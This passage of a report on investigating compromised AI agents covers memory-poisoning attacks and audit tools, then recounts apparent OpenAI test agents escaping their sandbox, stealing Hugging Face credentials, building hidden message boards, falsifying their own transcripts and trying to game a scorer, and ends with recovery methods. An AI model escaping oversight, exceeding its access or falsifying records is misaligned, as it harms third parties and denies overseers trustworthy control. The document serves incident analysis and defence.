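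A false-alarm rate of 8% would be a problem in an accounts department. If NeuroTaint did equally well on the 2,000 invoices in the invented case, it would find about eight of the nine changed decisions but also flag about 159 others, so only one flag in 20 would be right. Real work might produce fewer false alarms, since many of the harmless test scenarios were designed to be confusing. Even at the 8% rate, someone would have to review about 167 decisions instead of all 2,000.

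The detection rate also depended on the agent's model. The main test used GPT-4.1 mini. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint flagged only 55% of the scenarios meant to show influence, apparently because the stronger model resisted many attacks before they reached a sink. The other 45% therefore includes both attacks that NeuroTaint missed and attacks that never succeeded.

### Ranking suspect memories

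When investigators already suspect the agent's memory, they need to know which entries to remove. MemAudit, the method that Tan and colleagues developed, gives every entry a score based on two kinds of evidence. The first comes from replay. For a stored entry m,

I(m) = h(q, y) − h(q, f(q, R(q, M \ {m})))

- q is the request that led to the harm, and y is the agent's harmful output.
- M is the whole memory, and M \ {m} is the memory without entry m.
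- R(q, M \ {m}) is what the agent retrieves for that request once m is gone.
- f is the agent's new output, given the request and those entries.
- h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one.

I(m) is 1 if removing the entry turns a harmful output into a harmless one, and 0 if the output stays harmful. MemAudit adds up these values over all known harmful events.

The second kind of evidence is how well an entry fits with the rest of the memory:

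S(m) = Σ w(m, n) × sim(m, n)

The sum runs over the entries n that are closest to m in meaning. Here sim measures how similar two entries are, and w measures how far they contradict each other, as judged by a smaller language model. An entry that contradicts others on the same subject therefore gets a high score. After converting both scores to a common scale, MemAudit combines them:

score(m) = α × I(m) + (1 − α) × S(m)

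The weight α is 0.6, so replay counts for slightly more than structure.

Suppose note 1 in the invented memory says that the supplier's missing delivery records are normal, note 2 is about another company, and note 3 says that the same supplier always sends signed records. A contradiction counts against both notes, so notes 1 and 3 each get 1 for structure. Replay distinguishes them because only removing note 1 changes approval D. Note 1 scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, note 2 scores 0, and note 3 scores 0.4.

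Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit against the planted-reasoning attack on two tasks, answering questions and shopping online, with three models. The attacker had written 15% or 20% of the memory. Before the audit, the attack succeeded 50% to 83% of the time. Removing the top-ranked entries reduced this to zero in five of the six combinations of task and model. For the sixth, the paper reports 10% in one table and zero in another. Deleting the same number of entries at random barely helped. Using replay alone left success rates of 28% to 48%, and using structure alone left 32% to 50%.

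MemAudit stopped working once planted entries made up about a quarter of the memory. Attacks then succeeded between 40% and 87% of the time, roughly as often as before the audit. Removing one planted entry leaves others that produce the same harm, and the planted entries are consistent with one another, so they no longer look out of place. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the whole memory in such cases.

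The results are also sensitive to the weight. With α at 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, the attack still succeeded between 19% and 40% of the time. Because the optimum is so narrow, it may not work well outside these two tests. An investigator could check a ranking by testing whether the same entries stay at the top under several weights.

### One graph for the whole agent

Investigators may need to connect a poisoned memory, a badly chosen tool and a message to another agent. Li and colleagues propose a single graph that links such events, called Agent-BOM after the "bill of materials" that lists a product's parts. One of its two layers contains the agent's lasting components, such as its model, instructions, tools and long-term memory. The other contains what happens in a session, from outside input through goals, context, reasoning and decisions to actions and their results. Arrows show which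 component each step used and which messages passed between agents. Labels show each item's source, how far the organisation trusts it, and, for actions, whether a person confirmed them.

An audit rule in this graph has four parts: a starting point, a backward walk, a forward walk, and conditions that the whole path must meet. For the invented company, a rule could start at an approval without a delivery record, walk backward to the material the approval was based on, and walk forward to the payment. It would report a violation only if the approval relied on an outsider's claim and the company had sent the money. A plain dependency walk would keep every path, regardless of its source or result.

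The conditions are only as reliable as the labels they use. Outsiders wrote invoices A, C and D, so a source label can't distinguish between them. The rule needs a record of what the approval was based on. If that record comes from the agent's written reasoning, it is no more reliable than the agent's other explanations.

Li and colleagues built the graph for OpenClaw, an agent program whose model chooses its own steps, and staged four attacks that combined ten types of risk. In one, the agent stored the attacker's deletion command in memory and later used it to delete its own workspace. Tracing the graph backward from the deletion led to the stored entry, and then to the outside message in the earlier session. The graph connected cause and effect in all four attacks, which shows that the method can work. But the paper reports no tests on harmless sessions and no error rates, so it doesn't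 establish how often the method works.

### Limits of the records and of replay

All these methods depend on the log. Li and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with it, which is a strong assumption when the suspected agent has wide permissions. In an example from the six cyber security agencies, an agent deletes firewall logs. A company should therefore store its logs where no agent's credentials can change them. It can also compare the gateway's record with those of the bank and the accounts system, because an approval that appears in only one of them points to a gap.

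Replay can establish only so much, because an agent's decisions can vary by chance from run to run. If the invented agent approves a certain invoice in 60% of runs even without the false note, a single replay without the note will usually end in approval and suggest that the note had no effect. With 100 runs, investigators could estimate the approval rate to within about ten percentage points. Running 100 replays with the note and 100 without it for each of the 120 invoices the note reached would take 24,000 runs, so it makes sense to start with the largest payments.

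Replay also needs the same model, and providers retire old versions. A successor may behave differently, as the drop in NeuroTaint's results with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests. Investigators who replayed the invented agent's decisions on a stronger model might see it ignore the false note and wrongly conclude that the original agent had ignored it too. Companies that run models on their own machines can keep the old version. Others can ask for continued access in the contract, and should save the original outputs in any case. Investigators also need saved copies of what each tool returned, because a purchase order may have changed since then. They also need a way to stop the replayed agent from making payments again.

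Those copies create a privacy problem, because a log of everything an agent reads duplicates customer letters, bank details and contracts, and would be valuable to a thief. Mishra and Sharad avoid this by recording no content, but then their log can't be used for a replay. Deleting content early is also risky. In the invented case, the clerk found the false note after 40 working days, about eight weeks, and a company that kept content for 30 days would have already deleted the invoice that planted it. Goli recommends more detailed records for agents that move money or change data than for those that summarise public documents, which limits the sensitive copies to where they are most useful.

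Storage costs depend mainly on scale. The simulation by Mishra and Sharad covered 4 million to 1 billion events a day. At 588 bytes each, those events take up about 2.4 to 588 gigabytes a day, excluding any content. The invented agent handles about 50 invoices a day, so even full copies of everything it reads would cost little to keep.

Investigators can trace the graph only as far as the organisation's own records go. If the invented agent sends a statement to another firm's translation agent, the company can see what it sent and what came back, but not what the translator read in between. Investigators tracing a false figure backward can identify the translator as a possible source, but they need the other firm's logs to go further. The two firms can prepare for this by attaching a shared identifier to every request, so that each can later find the matching entries in its own log.

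## How OpenAI and Hugging Face established what agents had done in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber security skills left their isolated test environment, entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and copied private data and credentials. For about a day that month, the two companies did not know they were investigating the same incident.

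*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the test's instructions limited each agent to one specific weakness in one program. The agents left the test although no outsider had hijacked them and nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. They were compromised only in the sense that OpenAI could no longer trust them to stay within their authority. Investigators therefore had no attacker to identify, but they still had to find out what the agents had touched and left behind.

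### From the first warnings to the match

OpenAI had warnings for almost two months before it understood them. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July incident do not grasp the significance of the messages |
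| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents scanning the internal network | Responders trace the activity to a test called ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI rebuilds the service and resumes its cyber security tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that AI agents have broken in | It does not know which model runs them |
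| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI does not yet suspect its own agents |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and begin stopping the test, but see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asks Hugging Face to replace them | Hugging Face has already replaced two of them because of the break-in |

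On 27 June, the responders identified which test was causing the activity. They could not tell from this what else its agents had reached or might reach next, and the test kept running.

The credentials served as a shared identifier because they are long random strings, which two unrelated investigations would not both find by chance. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that OpenAI had just identified as the agents' own file store. OpenAI could make the match because it had preserved the files in that account before removing them from public view. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible only by asking Hugging Face to revoke credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, eight days after the attack had ended.

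### What a shared credential did to attribution

Until early July, many of OpenAI's agents shared one credential for the internal service that supplied them with software packages. Agents had turned this service into a message board, where they left notes and files for one another. The shared credential could show that an agent had left a note, but not which agent. OpenAI withdrew the credential from new tasks on 5 and 6 July, but this did not make notes easier to trace. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents that rebuilt the board on 8 July wrote to it without logging in.

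The names on the notes were also weak evidence of who wrote them, because agents chose their own names and any agent could use another's. On 13 July, one agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, out of tens of thousands on the board.

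Wijk and colleagues therefore used each message's content to identify the agent that wrote it. They searched the agents' transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions step by step, for the step that posted the message. A company that kept only the service's access log could not have done this.

Hugging Face had a similar problem, because the agents had found 14 working credentials that its users had exposed on the internet. If an agent used one of these, the log would attribute its actions to the user.

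### How each party counted

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported "more than 17,000 recorded events". A later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), refined this to about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 clusters, between 9 and 13 July. The agents had used an outside computer as a base. While shutting them out, Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs they had left there and matched the logged commands with its own platform's records. The agents had encrypted many of the commands, and an AI model deciphered most of these.

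The figure counts only recovered actions, so it leaves out anything the agents did that left no trace in those logs. It also includes actions from before the break-in. A daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts 4,914 of the actions, or 28%, on 9 and 10 July, and OpenAI dates the agents' first access to data inside Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July.

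The count of attacking agents came from a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, which OpenAI invited to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood. OpenAI gave the reviewers about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents. The reviewers used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read every transcript and flag attacks on Hugging Face and steps that clearly supported an attack, such as searching the internet for exposed credentials. By this measure, about 700 agents took part.

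Dividing the 17,600 actions by the 700 agents would not give a meaningful average, because the 700 include any agent that only searched for credentials, and such an agent may not appear in Hugging Face's logs at all.

| Account | Evidence it drew on | What it could not see directly | Period | Main count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own platform's records and logs from the agents' outside base | The agents' full reasoning, and the model behind them until OpenAI came forward | 9 to 13 July | About 17,600 actions |
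| OpenAI | Its network logs, the transcripts and the message board | Hugging Face's internal records, except what Hugging Face shared | 20 April to 29 July | 41 Hugging Face servers on which agents ran code |
| Wijk and colleagues | A copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI's systems and the main model itself | 26 June to 13 July, mostly from 7 July | About 700 attacking agents |

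The periods differ because the parties were answering different questions. Hugging Face needed to know when agents were acting against it. OpenAI's chronology starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a stray file to the package service, and its response continued until 29 July, when it shut down the last known version of the main model. The compromise window lasted from about five days to 100 days, depending on which events mark its start and end.

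### How the early estimates changed

Wijk and colleagues revised their findings substantially over three visits to OpenAI. By the end of the first, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A report based on this set could have counted no more than that many attackers. On the second visit, they took 15 messages about the attack and could trace only three to an agent in the set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board.

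They tested the larger set with 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact steps that posted them, and another six only to the responsible agent. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. With one miss in 100, a standard 95% confidence interval starts at about 94.5%, so the claim is slightly stronger than the sample supports. The check also covers only agents that posted. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both the messages and the transcripts.

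The explanation of the agents' motive also changed. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the answers to the test, and OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation on 21 July. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of finding the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would also check how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the effort could not have raised their scores.

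This correction widens the scope of an investigation beyond the test files the agents copied. Agents trying to deceive a scorer, rather than only to find answers, also have a reason to falsify the records of their own work, and some did.

### Whether the agents had altered the evidence

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified entries so that a recorded command or result differed from the real one. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. They found no agent that had successfully rewritten earlier entries, but could not rule it out. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator control of the systems that held it, but the three investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board in a way that mattered.

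OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Yet agents had falsified entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors rely on other records, but neither report establishes whether they do.

The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, though they had reason to distrust it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had proposed a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocuous description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies in its analysis but are not confident that they would have noticed any. Still, the investigators could not have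 read so much material themselves in their six days at OpenAI.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands it needed them to read. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines.

### Whether anything ran the substituted software

From 9 July, agents tried to replace a trusted software image in OpenAI's package service with one of their own. A software image is a program packaged with everything it needs to start, so a machine that loaded the substitute would have run the agents' code. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution succeeded but "found no evidence that another workload pulled or executed the substituted image."

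That is weaker than showing that nothing ran the substitute image. Every workload that used the trusted image could have been influenced, and it is not known whether the substitute reached any of them. To rule this out, OpenAI would need a complete record of requests for the image up to the time it took the service out of use, stored where the agents could not change it. Agents obtained administrator rights over the service on 13 July, and OpenAI's report does not identify the logs it searched.

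Wijk and colleagues provide some independent support. They report that the agents worked hard to get their modified programs loaded, but they never saw an agent succeed. Success would have helped many agents with their own tasks, so the agents had good reason to announce it on the board. Probably, then, nothing ran the image before 13 July, when this evidence ends. For the following week, outsiders have only OpenAI's statement.

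In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets, and described its own software images and packages as "verified clean". Verification is a positive test, which a company can do by comparing a package with a trusted copy. The disclosure doesn't explain how Hugging Face verified its images and packages.

### Material left for later agents

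Later agents used material that earlier ones had left behind. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different internal model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in an openly readable part of the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. Wijk and colleagues also saw signs that a later group rediscovered the message board after 13 July and copied the first group's way of signing messages.

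By then, many of the original agents were no longer running. A large share had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, more than a day before Hugging Face shut out the rest. Wijk and colleagues do not know why they stopped together. Stopping the agents did not end their influence, as with the false note in the invented invoice agent's memory.

Deleting the material may not be enough either. OpenAI erased every message on the board when it rebuilt the package service in early July, but agents had set up a new board by 8 July. OpenAI notes that these agents had been in training while the old board was in use, which may have made the idea more obvious to them. In the transcripts, however, the agent that founded the main board took about seven hours to get from its first test entry to its first message, and seems to have worked out the idea from what it saw around it. Training may still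 have had an effect, because an agent following a trained tendency can appear to be working out an idea for the first time.

### What happened to the models

An internal research model powered about 95% of the attacking agents. After the incident, OpenAI had AI monitors search the reasoning from a training run that contributed to this model. During the run, attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Some of the misconduct earned rewards, and training makes conduct similar to what it rewards more likely.

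OpenAI concludes that this reinforcement may have contributed to the later behaviour. The evidence is a trend within one run, and OpenAI had tuned its monitors with hindsight to recognise this kind of conduct. OpenAI reports no direct measurement, which would require comparing the model with one trained without those rewards.

Staff had reported all work with this family of models shut down by 23 July, and had locked the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the main model and the models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another version that the first search had missed. It moved the family's saved versions to restricted storage and removed the other copies. A list of every saved version and its descendants, kept like an authority inventory, should make such a search quicker and more reliable.

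OpenAI does not define "derived model". The term clearly covers a model trained further from the same weights, but it could also include one trained on the research model's output. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate this because the agreed scope excluded the question of whether the research model would eventually have supplied training data for OpenAI's products. OpenAI also removed some of their text about how the model was trained and used, citing intellectual property.

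OpenAI said on 28 July that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the break-in, but this does not rule out that such a model was related to one that had. The model behind the events of 19 July belonged to the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next model, although the later stage of its training was different. No published evidence shows that a released model inherited the misconduct, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to rule this out.

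GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, stayed in public use, although some agents running it took part in the attack. In the test, it had run without the safeguards that OpenAI's products have. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, cut models' tendency to compromise outside systems by more than 99%. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the product available, but the tendency remains in the model and could matter wherever someone runs it without those safeguards.

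Locking a model away is better than deleting it, because investigators need the original to replay its decisions. In this case, however, locking the research model away also prevented Wijk and colleagues from running it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't run it either. Nobody could therefore test whether an agent would have joined the attack without the messages it had read. A sealed copy for investigators would have made that test possible. If another model might be derived from the affected one, a developer could show from its records that the model used neither the affected model's weights nor its output. If the records can't show this, the developer could test the model in a similar situation, with an impossible task and a way to contact other agents, before using it again.

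Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks and that its new safeguards add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. OpenAI said the safeguards were not a direct reaction to this incident alone.

### The clean-up

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of programs that agents had started, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. These figures cover only what the responders found. OpenAI also wiped the machines it knew the agents had compromised, started rebuilding the cluster they belonged to, and withdrew the package service from the test environment. Agents had also read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud storage on 19 July. The technical report doesn't give the number OpenAI replaced.

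Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in and rebuilt the affected machines. It replaced the credentials it knew the agents had taken, began replacing others as a precaution, and advised users to replace theirs. It has not published a count of the credentials. On 16 July, it was still assessing whether the agents had reached customers' data. It later reported in a timeline that they had accessed the content of five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests. OpenAI adds that they downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. One agent also proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, which never became part of the product.

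### What remains undisclosed

In late July, Forlini (2026) contrasted OpenAI's short update with Hugging Face's 23 pages in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI published a 38-page technical report in August. But Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report omits the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents and includes none of the code or system evidence that Hugging Face had published. Without the prompt, outsiders can't repeat the test under the same conditions.

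The independent investigation filled only some of these gaps. OpenAI set the investigation's dates, could remove any non-public information, and limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues say the removals did not affect their conclusions, except in the cases they mark. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions.

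Their scope excluded the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repairs. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but doesn't specify which ones in its report. There is therefore little independent confirmation of OpenAI's accounts of the derived models and the clean-up.

OpenAI's search for other affected organisations was also incomplete when the company first described the results. On 28 July, it said it had identified no other activity of comparable severity or scale. Two weeks later, its review found the June entry into the Australian statistics service. That incident was smaller, so the 28 July statement may still have been accurate.

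## Reversing actions and reviewing past decisions

Hugging Face could rebuild its machines and replace the credentials that OpenAI's agents had taken, but it could not undo the copying of its private data. Recovering from a compromised agent involves four separate tasks, illustrated below using the invented company, where a false note led the invoice agent to approve nine invoices without delivery records.

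| Task | In the invented company | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent | Disable its credential and hold the 4 p.m. payment run | The note and the nine approvals |
| Restoring altered systems | Delete the note and anything the agent derived from it; correct the invoices' status | Payments that have already left |
| Compensating for actions nobody can undo | Ask the supplier to repay what the company did not owe | Decisions that nobody has checked |
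| Deciding again | Have a clerk decide the nine invoices afresh, and perhaps others | Whatever the review misses |

The company should stop the agent first because an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation with further actions, as the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). Staff should then copy the agent's memory for the investigators before deleting anything. They also have to reassess each of the nine invoices before asking for any money back, because the company did owe two of them.

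### Why a backup erases later work

Restoring a backup from before the compromise also removes everything recorded since then. In the invented company, the backup would be 40 working days old, so restoring it would remove the nine approvals along with the records of the other 1,991 decisions, and the accounts would no longer match the bank.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, showed on a small scale that undoing an agent's action can also erase later work by others. In one test, an agent edited a file, and a simulated colleague then edited another paragraph. Restoring the original file erased the colleague's work. A merge that compared the original with both later versions preserved it, but could not resolve overlapping edits. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had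 before the agent acted, so comparing it with the backup would not have revealed the loss.

A backup also has to survive the attack. In tests reported in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), backups that the compromised agent could reach did not survive attacks that also targeted them. Backups in protected storage restored the agent after all eight attacks tested.

### Selective recovery from 2005 to 2011

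Long before AI agents, computer scientists worked on removing an intruder's changes while keeping everyone else's. *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) describes a tool that logs what programs do to files and network connections. Taser marks everything that depends on the intrusion as tainted. It then rebuilds each tainted file from an older copy by repeating only the legitimate changes.

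In six staged incidents, restoring a snapshot taken just before the attack would have reverted 633 to 1,877 legitimate operations after one day and 2,557 to 5,338 after a week. Taser's policies reverted at most 11 legitimate operations and missed at most two of the changes they should have reversed.

Those results depended on a list of files that Taser was set to ignore. In one incident, the attacker edited the password file, which every later login read, so all those logins looked tainted. Once the researchers exempted the file, two of the three policies missed the attacker's return two days later. The invented agent's memory causes the same difficulty when a log treats the whole memory as a single item.

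Taser could remove a tainted change but could not work out what a legitimate program would have done without it. Retro, which Kim, Wang and colleagues presented in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* in 2010, works this out by rerunning the program. It reverses the attacker's action, finds later actions whose inputs changed as a result, and reruns them with the corrected inputs. It skips actions whose inputs are effectively the same as before. Six of the ten test scenarios needed no help from a person, two needed someone to confirm that a login was the attacker's, and two required the user to redo some work by hand. Logging slowed the computer by 35% to 127% and took up 4 to 150 gigabytes a day.

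Warp extended this method to websites in 2011. When an administrator learns of a security flaw, they apply the fix retroactively, and Warp reruns the page visits that the flaw could have affected. Chandra, Kim and colleagues report in *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* that Warp repaired all six of their test incidents. For one attack, it reran 14 of 1,011 page visits on a site with 100 users, and still 14 of 50,011 with 5,000 users. Two other attacks required it to rerun every visit, which took about ten times as long as the original work. Warp could not undo the disclosure of private data.

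An AI agent is harder to rerun than a website because it may answer differently the second time. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that an application with random behaviour has many possible repaired states, and that Warp guarantees only one of them. If the invented company reran all 2,000 decisions and accepted the new results, some sound approvals would become referrals by chance alone. The company should therefore change a past decision only when it has evidence that the compromise affected that decision.

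### Undo and rollback for AI agents

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability in agents with lasting memory. It finds that most systems do not identify a limited set of decisions to repair after someone discovers a bad record.

The closest successor to Retro is the method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Once someone has identified a faulty memory, the method follows recorded links to every claim, action and later memory that used it. It keeps those that an unaffected source also supports, disables unsupported memories that repeat a fact from the faulty one, and reruns only the steps that the final answer needs.

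On 150 test cases, this method produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time and kept every sound memory. The next best method, in which a language model judged what to repair, was correct 77.3% of the time. But when the agent used its repaired memory again, the failure recurred in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the other method. A corrected answer is therefore weak evidence that the agent is sound. One unaffected source is also enough to preserve a conclusion, even if the source supports only part of that conclusion. In the invented company, a delivery record for half an order could preserve an approval of the whole invoice.

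Agents do not reliably clean up their own memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) planted false content in 310 scenarios, using 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. Where the content took hold, the agents removed or neutralised it and kept every sound memory they were required to keep in 56.1% of cases. The researchers judged this by checking the stored memory, not by accepting an agent's claim to have deleted something.

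Knowing where each memory came from seems to help more than inspecting its wording. The test in *memorywire* (2026) scores a repair as

RC = H(ER, UR) × RR

where ER measures how much planted content the repair removes, UR how much useful content it keeps, and RR how well it prevents the planted content from returning. H is the harmonic mean, which is low if either of its inputs is low, so wiping the whole memory scores zero. Software that looks for suspicious content scored 0.036, because a plausible false statement about a supplier doesn't look like an attack. Records of each entry's source worked best, although the developers of memorywire also designed the test.

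### Actions that nobody can undo

All these methods repair an agent's own records. Waghmare and Sufi set out three conditions for undoing an action completely: a full record of the earlier state, the ability to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. An approval by the invented agent can meet all three conditions until the payment run, after which the bank has acted on it.

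They also rated 536 tools that agents use. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 in the class for irreversible actions. These ratings are drafts. One of the two authors reviewed a sample of 150 tools with an AI model's help, rating 67 higher and six lower and leaving two unrated, so the true share of tools in the irreversible class could be larger.

For such actions, engineers borrow the saga from databases, which pairs each step of a long task with a compensating step, such as a refund for a charge. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this to agents. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the compensating step and its inputs, because the model may invent them. If the company's agent demanded repayment of the wrong invoice, it would harm an innocent supplier. *Agent libOS* (2026) therefore treats compensation as an action that needs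 its own authorisation. For each action in the authority inventory, the company could list a compensating step and the name of the person who may order it.

Restoring an agent can cause it to repeat an irreversible action. Systems such as *AgentRewind* (2026) return an agent and its working environment to an earlier checkpoint. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the agent may then send a slightly different version of a request it has already made, which the outside service treats as new. Before restarting the invoice agent, the company should compare its records with the bank's, or it may pay a supplier twice.

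### Which decisions to review

The invented company can review all 2,000 decisions, the 120 that the false note reached, or the nine that changed on replay. Reviewing only the nine assumes that replay catches every altered decision. Suppose it catches 90% and raises no false alarms. Then nine found implies about

9 ÷ 0.9 = 10

altered decisions, so about one remains among the other 111. This might be an invoice whose delivery record covers only part of the order, which the agent happened to approve again on replay. The company can estimate the catch rate by planting false notes in a copy of the agent and counting how many of the altered decisions replay detects.

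As with approval in advance, a review is worth its cost when

p × R > k

where p is the chance that a review would change the outcome, R is the loss that the company could still put right, and k is the cost of the review. Suppose a careful review takes half an hour and costs €20.

| Invented decisions | Number | Chance that a review changes the outcome | Cost of reviewing all | Worth reviewing above |
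|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed on replay | 9 | High | €180 | Almost any amount |
| Reached by the note, unchanged on replay | 111 | About 1 in 111 | €2,220 | €2,220 |
| Not reached | 1,880 | Say, 1 in 10,000 | €37,600 | €200,000 |

The company should review all nine, and any of the 111 from which it could still recover more than about €2,200. Reviewing the rest would cost more than it saved, since the agent's limit is €5,000 per invoice. But the 1 in 10,000 chance depends on good logs. If the logs often failed to record which notes the agent had read, the chance might be 1 in 100, and the company would need to review every unreached decision worth more than €2,000.

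R should include losses to other people. The invented refund agent saved the company money each time it refused a valid refund, so a calculation based only on the company's losses would justify reviewing none of those refusals.

### The Dookhan cases

Massachusetts faced a similar problem with the work of Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a state drug laboratory. She often tested only a few samples in a batch but reported results for all of them, and she turned some negative samples positive. Her work may have affected more than 40,000 criminal cases. In 2013 she pleaded guilty to tampering with evidence.

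Dookhan said she might not be able to identify the cases in which she had tested properly. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017), the court therefore presumed misconduct in a defendant's case if Dookhan had signed the drug certificate before the conviction. In the terms used for the invoice agent, defendants did not have to prove reach. Those who had pleaded guilty still had to prove effect, by showing a reasonable probability that they would have chosen a trial if they had known of the misconduct.

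By 2016, prosecutors had listed more than 20,000 defendants in over 24,000 cases. They sent about 21,000 letters that September, and 5,767 came back undelivered. By late October, defendants had filed only 20 motions.

In January 2017, the court refused for the second time to dismiss all the cases at once. It reasoned that many defendants could still have a fair new trial, and that some might not want their cases reopened. Instead, it gave prosecutors 90 days to review every case and either drop the conviction or certify that they could prove the drug's identity without Dookhan's work. For the cases they kept, prosecutors had to pay for new notices, and defendants who couldn't afford a lawyer would get one.

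The dissent in *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* called this "too little and too late" and argued for dismissing every case. The Suffolk County District Attorney (2017) welcomed the ruling as another rejection of mass dismissal. But in April the court announced that it had dismissed 21,587 cases at the prosecutors' request, nearly nine in ten of those on their lists (*Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach*, 2017).

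The evidence about Dookhan had hardly changed, but prosecutors now had to do the work and bear the cost of defending a conviction. Most of the convictions appear to have been for possession alone, and almost all the defendants had served their sentences. Few such cases were worth retrying, and prosecutors avoided the cost of sending a notice in each case they dropped.

#### Where the comparison fails

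A company with good logs can replay an agent's decisions and separate most of the altered ones from the rest, which nobody could do with Dookhan's work. A company without such logs is in much the same position as the court, and should not expect the people affected to prove which decisions were altered when its own records can't show it.

Dismissing a conviction also helps the person the corrupted source may have wronged, whereas reversing a payment can hurt someone innocent. The company in the invented example owed the money on most of the 120 invoices that the note reached, so cancelling them all would mainly deny a supplier payment for genuine deliveries.

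Refunds are closer to the Dookhan cases. Suppose the invented refund agent refused 500 requests averaging €20 each during the compromise window, and 400 of them were valid. Reviewing all 500 would cost €10,000. Paying them all without review would cost only €2,000 more than the company owed, and customers would get their money sooner.

The stakes also differ, because a drug conviction can lead to deportation or the loss of a home. The state owes defendants due process, but no court supervises a company's review of its refunds, so the company itself has to decide who carries the burden of proof.

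### Whom to tell

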